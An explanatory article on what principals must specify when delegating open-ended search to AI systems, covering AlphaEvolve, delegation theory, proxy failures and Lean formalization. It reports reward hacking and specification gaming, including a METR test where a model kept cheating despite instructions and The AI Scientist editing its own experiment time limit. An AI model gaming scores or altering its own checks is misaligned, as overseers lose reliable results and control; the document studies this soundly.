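# What to specify in advance when delegating open-ended search to AI

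## Delegated search and the parts of a task specification

Delegated search is the practice of giving an AI system a problem whose answer nobody knows and letting it generate and test possible answers by itself. The principal is the person or organisation that wants the result. The searcher is the AI system, or group of systems, that carries out the search. A candidate is any possible result the searcher considers, such as a program, proof, molecule or hypothesis. The specification is everything the principal fixes about the task, in words or code, before the search starts. Companies already delegate many kinds of search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report on one searcher, lists work on DNA sequencing, electricity grids, chip design and freight routes.

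Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve in its data centres, where a scheduler called Borg assigns incoming computing jobs to machines. A machine with no memory left can take no more jobs, even if half its processors are idle, and this unused capacity adds up across a large fleet. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's engineers delegated the search for a better assignment rule.

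The engineers specified most of the task themselves. The rule had to be a function that takes a job's processor and memory needs and a machine's free processor and memory, and returns a priority score for that machine. Borg ruled out every machine that could not run the job before applying the function, so even a terrible function could not send a job to a machine where it did not fit. A simulator scored each candidate function on historical snapshots of Google's workloads. The search started from the rule then in use, and the engineers kept a set of recent workloads out of the search for a final check.

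They left the formula to the searcher. Write c for the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m for the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve arrived at

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum of the two ratios is smallest when c equals m, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use processor and memory in equal proportion. The separate terms c and m favour machines with plenty of spare capacity. Google deployed the rule across its fleet, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources that would otherwise go to waste. The engineers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network by trial and error. They preferred AlphaEvolve partly because they could read and debug a few lines of code, so their choice of search method also determined the form of the answer.

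### The generate-and-evaluate loop

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues designed for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check (*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, 2023). Their main example is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with n coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2, in which no three distinct points sum to zero when their coordinates are added modulo 3. The problem is to find how large such a collection can be. Mathematicians know the exact answer only for n up to 6.

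The user of FunSearch writes an evaluator, which is the program that scores candidates (in other searches an experiment or a human judge may do this work). For cap sets the score is the size of the set. The user also writes a skeleton, a simple program that starts from an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that does not break the rule. The function that assigns priorities starts out trivial, with the same value for every point, and it is the only part that the search may change. The loop then runs as follows:

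1. A database holds the valid programs so far with their scores, split into separate populations called islands. The system picks an island and draws two programs from it, with a preference for high scores and short code.
2. It places the two programs in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of a third function with an empty body.
3. A language model writes the missing body.
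4. The evaluator runs the new program and discards it if it exceeds its time or memory limit or produces an invalid output.
5. A program that survives goes into the database with its score, and the cycle begins again. Every four hours the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving one.

The language model can be wrong nearly all the time, as long as the evaluator can identify a good result. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples for its results, and in eight dimensions only four of 140 runs found a cap set of 512 points, which was larger than any known before. The evaluator is also the weak point, because the loop keeps whatever scores well and has no other check.

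AlphaEvolve uses this loop on a larger scale. The user marks the blocks of code that may be changed, and language models propose edits that can run to hundreds of lines. The evaluator may take hours and return several scores, and the user can order tests by difficulty so that weak candidates drop out early. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the simplest case, the user supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify.

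In both systems, a fixed algorithm decides which earlier programs feed the next round. *AgentDiscover* (2026) also gives that decision to a coding agent, which can use, combine or replace the classical selection rules. A stronger model then improves both the search and the candidates. The principal still controls the evaluator but has reason to distrust it, because the same work found that several evaluators from earlier research rewarded candidates that exploited flaws in the scoring.

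### Closed and open-ended search

A search is closed when the principal knows what form the answer will take, has an exact test for it, and has a procedure that is sure to find it. A search is open-ended when the form of the answer, the route to it, or both are unknown when the principal writes the task.

| Field | Closed search | Open-ended search |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Find the largest cap set in two dimensions by trying every subset of the nine points | Find a larger cap set in eight dimensions than anyone has found |
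| Program synthesis | Find the shortest program of at most three instructions that computes a given function on 8-bit numbers | Find a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with fewer multiplications than the best known method |
| Design | Pick the lightest beam in a catalogue that carries a given load | Rewrite an arithmetic circuit so that it takes less area and power and still computes the same function |
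| Laboratory science | Measure every compound in a collection and report which one blocks an enzyme best | Find out why some tumour cells survive a drug that kills the rest |

The open-ended tasks differ in how precisely the principal can define success in advance. For the cap set, the matrices and the circuit, the principal can say exactly what would count as success, but not how to achieve it. For the tumour cells, nobody can say beforehand whether the answer will be a mutation, a protein or a flaw in the experiment. (Even the closed laboratory task can be tested only to within the instrument's error.) AlphaEvolve handles tasks with a known test. Novikov and colleagues name its need for automatic evaluation as its main limitation, which excludes work that requires experiments by hand. Other groups are trying to move beyond tasks with a known test. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific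 Discovery?* (2026) extends Station, a system of several cooperating AI agents, from tasks with an explicit score to research questions for which no score can guide the exploration.

Some researchers use "open-ended search" more narrowly. Ecoffet, Clune and colleagues (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, contrast it with directed search, in which a formal objective expresses the desired outcome. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions, such as survival and reproduction among simulated organisms, and the incentive is only a guess about what might lead to something valuable. They would classify the cap set search as directed. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness through novelty and learnability with respect to an observer. The broader sense is more useful for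 writing a specification, since an unknown route is enough to produce answers that the principal did not foresee.

### What a specification contains

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026), a set of case studies on coding agents in research, describes the human role as shifting from writing code to writing a "research contract" that specifies the task, its evaluators, and the rubrics for passing from one stage to the next. A full specification has eight parts.

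- The problem statement describes what the principal wants and gives the background that the searcher needs.
- The acceptance criterion is the rule that decides whether a candidate counts as a result. The evaluator applies it.
- Hard constraints are conditions that no candidate may break, whatever its score.
- The standard of evidence sets how much support a result needs, and of what kind, before the principal relies on it.
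- The search budget is the number of candidates, or the amount of computation, money or time, that the search may use.
- Side-effect limits restrict what the search may change, use or reach outside its result, such as files, networks and other people's machines.
- Conditions for stopping or asking determine when the searcher must end the run and when it must return to the principal with a question.
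- The parts left free are the choices that the principal deliberately hands over.

In the Borg case, the simulator's score was the acceptance criterion, and removing unsuitable machines beforehand enforced a hard constraint. The recent workloads were part of the standard of evidence. They served as a held-out test, which the searcher can neither see nor query while it searches. The formula itself was left open for the search to vary.

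Principals often leave some of the eight parts of a task specification unwritten. The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues observed had no written rule for when to stop a run. They checked the score chart every day or every few days and judged from its shape whether the run deserved more time. That works as long as someone is watching, but a run can last for days and make thousands of calls to a language model.

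The position of a single line of code can determine what the search is free to change. According to Google Cloud's *Define the search space and decision variables*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, code outside the marked blocks is immutable. If the line that loads a machine-learning library is inside a marked block, the search can swap in a different library, but if it is outside, every candidate must use that one. Google Cloud recommends writing as many hard constraints as possible into the immutable code or the accompanying text. It also warns against fixing so much that only a few settings can vary, because an ordinary grid search, which tries every combination, could then handle the task.

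Users may not be able to write all this in advance. Bäuerle and colleagues followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months, and they argue that users typically do not fully know how to describe their objective before they begin. Users would launch a short exploratory run, look at the results, change the setup and start again, and only later commit to runs of several days. Google's internal tests had also found that users' first descriptions often lacked details the experiment needed. This is good evidence against expecting a correct first draft, but weaker evidence against specification itself, because each run still had a fixed evaluator and starting program, and the mathematicians learned by changing them between runs.

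### Proxies and the boat race

A principal can seldom measure exactly what they want, so they measure something close to it, called a proxy. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a proxy failing. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

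The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

This was a specification failure, because the result met the specification but wasn't what the principal wanted. Exploiting the gap between the two is called specification gaming, or reward hacking when the gap lies in a score. Neither term implies intent. The boat agent had no concept of a race, and training reinforced whatever raised the score. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, point out that a weak search algorithm may never find the intricate solution that a slightly wrong specification permits, while a strong one may. A specification that worked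 well with one searcher can therefore fail with a stronger one.

### Three sources of failure

Sometimes the principal left something out. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. The measurement was accurate, but the specification should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The boat race had the same problem, since the game counted targets correctly but the score didn't depend on finishing the race.

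In other cases the criterion is right but the evaluator measures it badly. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while a person judged its success through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. AlphaEvolve's users have similarly found candidates that exploit the scoring code. A test can also be too narrow. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used private tests to rescore programs that four search systems had evolved for competitive programming problems. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems examined, meaning that their gains on the visible tests did not carry over to the private ones. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points in the private tests although its visible score had risen. The held-out tests exposed the overfitting, but more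 careful wording of the task would not have helped.

The searcher may also ignore a rule that the principal stated. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often a model gamed its task under different instructions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the figures, which were 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the task's designer likely intended. This is not strictly a specification failure, because the result violates the specification. The remedy is to enforce the rule by means that the searcher cannot alter.

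These sources are not always easy to tell apart. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research, worked under a fixed time limit for each experiment and edited the code to change the limit. That could equally be called a broken rule or an oversight by the principal, who gave the system permission to modify experiment code and forgot to exempt the line containing the limit. Too much obedience also causes problems. *The Agentic Scientist* describes agents that followed their research contract too literally, a fault that could not be seen from the reported numbers alone.

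## How much a principal has to fix: two formal models

No principal can specify everything in advance, so it matters which omissions cause large losses. The possible loss differs greatly between two mathematical models. In the first, the principal can measure a candidate's value but knows nothing about the searcher's preferences, and can still secure at least half of the attainable value. In the second, the score omits something the principal cares about, and the loss can be unlimited.

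### Delegated search with a threshold

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, model a principal who cannot search alone. The searcher draws n candidates at random from a pool. Each is worth x to the principal and y to the searcher, and neither value is negative. The searcher sees all n candidates and shows the principal one. If the principal rejects it, both get nothing. Kleinberg and Kleinberg had people and firms in mind, such as companies that study ways to structure a merger and propose the one they prefer to the regulator. For an AI searcher, y can stand for whatever makes the system favour one acceptable candidate over another.

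If the principal accepts anything, the searcher proposes the candidate with the highest y, which may have a low x. The principal can do better by announcing a threshold θ before the search and accepting only a candidate whose x is at least θ. With a suitable θ, the principal expects at least half of what they would get by examining the same n candidates themselves and taking the one with the highest x. This holds even if the searcher's interests are directly opposed to the principal's.

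The proof is short. Choose θ so that the best of the n values of x has an even chance of reaching it. Write x* for that best value, and (xᵢ − θ)⁺ for the amount by which candidate i exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. The best value cannot be more than θ plus all the excesses together, so

E[x*] ≤ θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺].

With probability one half, at least one candidate qualifies. The searcher then proposes a qualifying candidate, because rejection would bring it nothing, and the principal gets at least θ. That contributes θ/2. The principal also collects candidate i's excess whenever i is the only one that qualifies, since the searcher has nothing else to offer. The chance that all the other candidates fall short is at least one half, and it does not depend on the value of candidate i. The excesses therefore contribute at least half of their sum, and the principal expects at least

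½ (θ + Σ E[(xᵢ − θ)⁺]) ≥ ½ E[x*].

The searcher's preferences affect the outcome only when two or more candidates qualify, and in those cases the proof ignores any value above θ. The principal can therefore set θ without knowing y. The principal does need to know n and how x is distributed, because these determine how good the best candidate is likely to be. Kleinberg and Kleinberg suggest that knowing how much effort the searcher has put in is more important than knowing how much it gains from its proposal.

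The argument comes from the theory of prophet inequalities. A gambler sees n random prizes one at a time and must either take the current one and stop or give it up for good. A prophet who knows all the prizes in advance takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn proved in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen threshold expects at least half as much as the prophet. Delegated search becomes this game if we line up the candidates by y, highest first. The searcher's favourite qualifying candidate is then the first in line whose x is above the threshold, which is the one the gambler would take. The principal never sees the line, but the gambler's guarantee holds for any order.

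In general, no procedure can guarantee the principal more than half of what they would expect from searching alone. Suppose that ordinary candidates are worth about 1 to the principal, that one long search in a thousand also turns up a candidate worth 1,000, and that the searcher prefers every ordinary candidate to the rare one. A principal who searched alone would expect about 2. If the principal accepts ordinary candidates, the searcher always has one to offer, and the principal gets about 1. Accepting only the rare candidate also yields 1 on average. A more elaborate procedure would not help, because Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the principal can reproduce the outcome of any other exchange of messages by fixing a list of acceptable candidates in advance and checking a single proposal against it.

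Stronger assumptions change the guaranteed share:

| Situation | Share of own-search value the principal can secure |
|---|---|
| The principal measures x; x and y may be related in any way | 1/2 |
| The principal measures x; x and y are independent and continuous | 1 − 1/e, about 0.63 |
| The principal measures both x and y; they are independent and continuous | close to 0.745 when n is large |
| Both sides know the options, but each option may prove infeasible and costs something to investigate | 1/2, after costs |
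| Both sides know the options, and the searcher can investigate only a limited number | about 0.32, after costs |

When the principal can also measure y, the rule sets a higher minimum x for candidates that the searcher likes more. Knowing y raises the guarantee only from 0.63 to 0.745, a modest gain for information that is hard to get. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (Bechtel and Dughmi, 2020) extends guarantees of this type to a large class of problems in which the searcher has to probe options to learn their value.

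### A worked case with ten candidates

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the searcher draws ten candidates. A principal who searched alone would choose the highest x of the ten, which averages 10/11, or about 0.909. With no threshold, the searcher proposes the candidate with the highest y. Because y is independent of x, the principal then gets 0.5 on average.

With a threshold θ, all ten candidates fall short with probability θ¹⁰. Otherwise the x of the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between θ and 1, and averages (1 + θ)/2. The principal therefore expects

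V(θ) = (1 − θ¹⁰)(1 + θ)/2.

This reaches its maximum of 0.828 near θ = 0.725. The principal gets 91% of the own-search value without knowing anything about y, and about one search in 25 returns nothing.

The threshold used in the proof does much worse here. It is 0.933, which the best of ten candidates has an even chance of meeting, and it yields 0.483. That is more than half of 0.909, as the proof guarantees, but less than the principal would get with no threshold. The guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible distribution, so a principal who knows the actual distribution should choose θ to suit it.

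Misjudging n also lowers the average result. For a hundred candidates, the best threshold is about 0.948. If the principal sets that threshold but the searcher draws only ten candidates, 59% of searches end with nothing and the average falls to 0.40. A principal should therefore choose the acceptance criterion and the search budget together.

### When the principal cannot measure x

All of this assumes that the principal measures x correctly when the proposal arrives. The assumption holds exactly for cap sets, where a natural threshold is the size of the largest known set. It failed in the boat race, where the score was only a proxy. An evaluator that makes random errors is also a problem, because each extra candidate is another chance to find one it overrates.

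In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) study a searcher that may misreport x to a principal who must pay to learn the true value. Inspecting a single proposal guarantees no fixed share of the best achievable value, because an inspection may cost so much that the principal should choose without one. Inspecting the options without consulting the searcher can also do badly. If only one option in a large set is good, the principal pays for many useless inspections when the searcher could have identified it at once. If consulting the searcher is free, the principal can secure at least a third of the best achievable value by either inspecting a single proposal or taking the option with the highest average value without inspection, whichever is better.

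In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) model a choice in which option i is worth vᵢ to the principal and vᵢ + bᵢ to the searcher. The principal knows the bias bᵢ but can never verify vᵢ, even for the chosen option. Here a threshold rule forbids every option whose bias is above some limit, much as a firm sets a budget for staff who choose equipment but do not pay for it.

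In one of their examples, there are ten options, each worth just under 1 with probability 1/10 and otherwise nothing, and the searcher's biases towards them are 1, 2 and so on up to 10. A difference of 1 in bias outweighs any difference in value, so the searcher always takes the permitted option with the largest bias. The principal gets about 0.1 on average whichever options they permit, but would get about 0.65 by searching themselves. With more options, the fraction of that value they get by delegating shrinks towards zero.

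Thresholds on bias look better when compared with the best possible list of permitted options. If the values of the options are independent, some threshold achieves at least a third of what that list would. This guarantee no longer holds if the searcher also has an outside option of uncertain value, meaning something it can do no matter what the principal forbids. Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that the loss is then severe only when the best list relies on rare and enormous values. When the values are correlated, even the best threshold can fall short by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of the least likely combination of values.

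These results also require the principal to know the searcher's bias, a requirement that *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) calls unrealistic for AI systems. A threshold on x can be set without knowing the bias, so the principal's effort is probably better spent on measuring x well than on working out what the searcher prefers.

Using several searchers can help, but the proof of this again depends on an assumption about their preferences. In *ALIGN*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have several language models generate candidate answers and submit one each, while another model acts as the principal and ranks the submissions. They prove that this principal can do at least as well as with a single model that draws the same total number of candidates. The proof assumes that the generating models are alike and that their preferences are not negatively correlated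 with the principal's. It also measures value by the ranking model's judgement, although that model is only a stand-in for the user.

### When the objective leaves something out

A search can also fail when every measurement is accurate and the searcher pursues only the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world, s, by L attributes, s₁ to s_L. For a machine part, these might be strength, cheapness and ease of repair. The principal's utility U(s) rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose the constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute, and attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. The principal gives the searcher a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the searcher changes the state until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

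If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Were one of them still above it, the searcher could lower that attribute, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This does little harm if the floors are comfortable. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for serious harm:

Two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every number u. The second is that for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that, if bₖ < B, optimising the proxy eventually brings the principal's utility down to u or below.

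Compact means closed and bounded. Roughly, the condition is that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This is typical where returns diminish, meaning each further gain in an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources. The theorem also requires an omitted attribute that can fall low enough to do real damage. When both conditions hold, the principal cannot avoid the damage by choosing the J attributes more cleverly, weighting them differently or using another optimisation algorithm. But the theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit, and a search that stops early may still do good.

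Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and their utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the system starts at (1, 3, 6, 7.35) and no attribute can fall below 0.

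| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7.35 | 4 | 17.35 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
| Proxy at its maximum with diversity and well-being fixed | 2.24 | 2.24 | 6 | 7.35 | 4.47 | 17.82 |
| Best possible total | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

Full optimisation more than triples the proxy and lowers the designers' total value by about 3.2, but the total can rise before it falls. Suppose the searcher first balances revenue and engagement, then shrinks diversity and well-being in proportion. The total climbs to 19.95 by the time the proxy reaches 10, and falls only after that. Someone who judged the proxy from the first part of the run would have thought it excellent.

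Because the attributes' floors are at zero, fully optimising this proxy always ends at a total of 14.14, which would be a gain for a system that started lower. The arbitrarily large losses in Theorem 2 require omitted attributes that can fall far below their starting values.

### Freezing attributes and updating the objective

One remedy is to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy matches the principal's preferences over the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the example, this raises the total by only 0.47, because the large improvements require giving up some well-being for revenue, which the freeze prevents.

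Freezing requires less of the principal than specifying a complete objective, because they don't have to decide how much diversity a unit of revenue is worth. They must still be able to tell when an attribute has changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is difficult when the omitted attributes are many and unknown, and practical measures of impact only approximate it.

The principal can also change the proxy during the search. In this version of the model, the principal inspects the state at regular intervals and either sends a new proxy or switches the searcher off. Without further assumptions, the safest policy is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the principal can react. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient searcher, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs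 the resources for attributes in the proxy. The principal should then choose the J attributes with the highest sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on attribute i. Close to the current state, any gain in this proxy is a real gain. If the searcher moves slowly enough to stay in that region until the next update, the principal's position improves at every step, though it need not reach the best possible state.

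Combining both remedies does reach it. At each update the principal puts only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute in the proxy, and the searcher holds the rest fixed. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute is 1/(2sᵢ), so the smallest attribute is the most sensitive. The first round trades well-being for revenue until both equal 5.24, which raises the total from 17.35 to 19.49. The second trades diversity for engagement and raises the total to 19.97. Two more rounds bring all four attributes to 5 and the total to 20.

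Each proxy in this sequence includes at most two attributes, but the principal has to know their own sensitivity to all four at every update. The searcher must also leave the principal free to make the updates, and the proof assumes that U is concave and C is convex. Updating therefore lets the principal postpone judging what matters, but they still have to do it in time to act on it. AlphaEvolve's users did something similar when they changed their set-ups between runs, with the advantage that no search was running while they decided what to change.

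### The case for complete specifications

One possible conclusion is that principals should write down everything that matters in a form a machine can check. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide such assurance, and point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months beforehand.

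Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy this kind of specification completely, unlike a score that a searcher can always raise. This relieves the pressure to optimise further. In the content recommender example, if the designers ask for revenue and engagement to total at least 10, the searcher can comply and still leave room for diversity and well-being at 5 each. The maximum total of 14.14 leaves no room for either. But the target does not require the searcher to use that room for diversity and well-being, so the principal still needs separate conditions for them.

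The proposal depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone can formalise what matters. Engineers routinely do this for automated controllers, such as by specifying that a robot must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. They acknowledge that writing a specification gets harder as systems operate in more open-ended settings. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice, for instance, would take a definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens to people who follow the advice.

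The second assumption is that the world model is accurate enough. In a simple case from Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, so a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability is only about 37%. The researchers argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach among its priorities and notes that such world models remain hard to build.

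This second difficulty hardly arises for some delegated searches. A principal needs no world model to specify that a proof must be valid or how a program's outputs must relate to its inputs, but does need one to specify a drug's effect on patients. The case for complete specification is therefore much stronger for mathematics and self-contained programs than for laboratory science.

### The case for planning around gaps

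Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that complete specification is routinely impossible and that designers should plan for what is missing. They liken a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would fix the reward for every action in every state of the world, and real contracts seldom come close. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

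The reasons for such gaps also apply to AI. People do not foresee every circumstance, and drafting a term for one they do foresee may not seem worth the effort. Courts cannot verify some conditions, just as designers cannot implement some rewards with known techniques. The parties may also leave a term open on purpose because they expect to know more later, and an incomplete contract can then be better than a complete one.

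More precise incentives can even make matters worse. In an example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have reason to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a designer should sometimes weaken or omit a reward for something easily measured to protect what the reward cannot capture. The content recommender had the same problem, since pushing the two measured attributes to their limit destroyed the other two.

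Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it moves across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human worker on the same terms will walk round it, because she understands that her contract implicitly forbids breaking things, and she might otherwise have to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel guilty. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will likewise need to consult norms outside their stated reward. They don't propose building in a fixed set of norms, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. It hardly matters if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, unless the people waiting for treatment regard it as sacred.

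This approach assumes that the searcher can work out the implied term and will follow it. An AI searcher may know the term but, unlike a human worker, have no reason to comply. The model in METR's 2025 test kept gaming its task even when the prompt spelled out the implied term. The approach also assumes that a relevant norm exists. Most people agree that a worker shouldn't break vases, but there is no general custom for how much accuracy a numerical program may give up for speed, so a principal who cares about that has to write it down.

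## Stating a mathematical problem so that a valid answer is the wanted one

In mathematics, a principal can have proofs checked by a proof assistant, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. Many AI systems now write proofs for one called Lean. The principal's main task is then to state the problem correctly, because an error in the statement lets the AI return a valid proof of a different statement from the one intended.

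### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. The kernel, a small program at Lean's core, checks every step of the proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use. Many of those definitions come from Mathlib, a large library that human experts check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended.

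Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a hasty formal version might state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean still accepts the false statement because it is meaningful.

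Someone would soon notice that slip, since nobody could prove the statement. Slips that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate of a fault, such as a counterexample. The variants overlap, so these counts are not error rates. Some faults came from Lean's arithmetic, which must return a value for every input. In Lean, 2/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 in the natural numbers. Other formal versions omitted half the question, for example by turning an inequality into an equality. One problem had contradictory hypotheses, which make a theorem true whatever its conclusion.

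It also matters which theorem the Lean code proves. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena post reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary.

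A formal proof and a written proof of the same theorem may use different arguments. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof it published in ordinary language. The Lean code proves a statement taken from a public collection, which *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes. The mismatch matters little to a principal who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to anyone who means to build on the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general, but this is a worst-case result, and people can still check a particular statement with care.

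### Fifty correct answers to the wrong questions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave an AI agent called Aletheia all 700 problems that the site then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and its built-in verifier passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Human mathematicians set aside 12 of these as ambiguous and graded the other 200.

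| Result | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

If the proofs had been formalized in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed candidates. The 50 based on a misreading of the problem would still have passed if the formal statement had contained the same misreading.

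Most of the 50 failed because of conventions. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often used another legitimate meaning of a technical term, such as "convolution". The additive convolution of two functions f and g at n adds up f(a)g(b) over all pairs (a, b) with a + b = n, while the Dirichlet convolution uses pairs with ab = n. A problem that is hard under one definition may be trivial under the other.

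Other failures occurred because the website had miscopied a problem or left out a condition. In a third group, the error was in Erdős's own writings. Problem 75 was the most awkward case. Aletheia solved a nontrivial problem that the website had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers. Feng and colleagues learned that the paper's formulation was flawed only after they consulted outside experts.

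The three causes need different remedies. The principal can prevent the first by including the definitions in the problem statement, and the second by comparing the statement with its source. The third requires someone who knows what the author intended. *Formal Conjectures* similarly divides errors in formal statements into mistranslations, omissions in the source, and mistakes in the source. Its maintainers have fixed 291 such errors, more than four-fifths of them mistranslations.

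Formalising a problem can also improve the original statement. Problem 978 asked whether the values f(n) of a polynomial of degree k are infinitely often free of (k − 2)th powers. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed extra hypotheses, including that k is not a power of two. The informal problem now includes them.

### Problems 124 and 741

In November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean by itself. Nguyễn (2025) started a thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, where Lean users discussed the claim. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the problem statement was right before anyone got excited.

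Bloom then confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question, but Erdős had asked it in two versions. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which Erdős published in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. The solution was short, about the level of a competition problem. The harder version appeared in a 1996 paper Erdős wrote with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof did not seem to apply to it. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and written it down wrongly.

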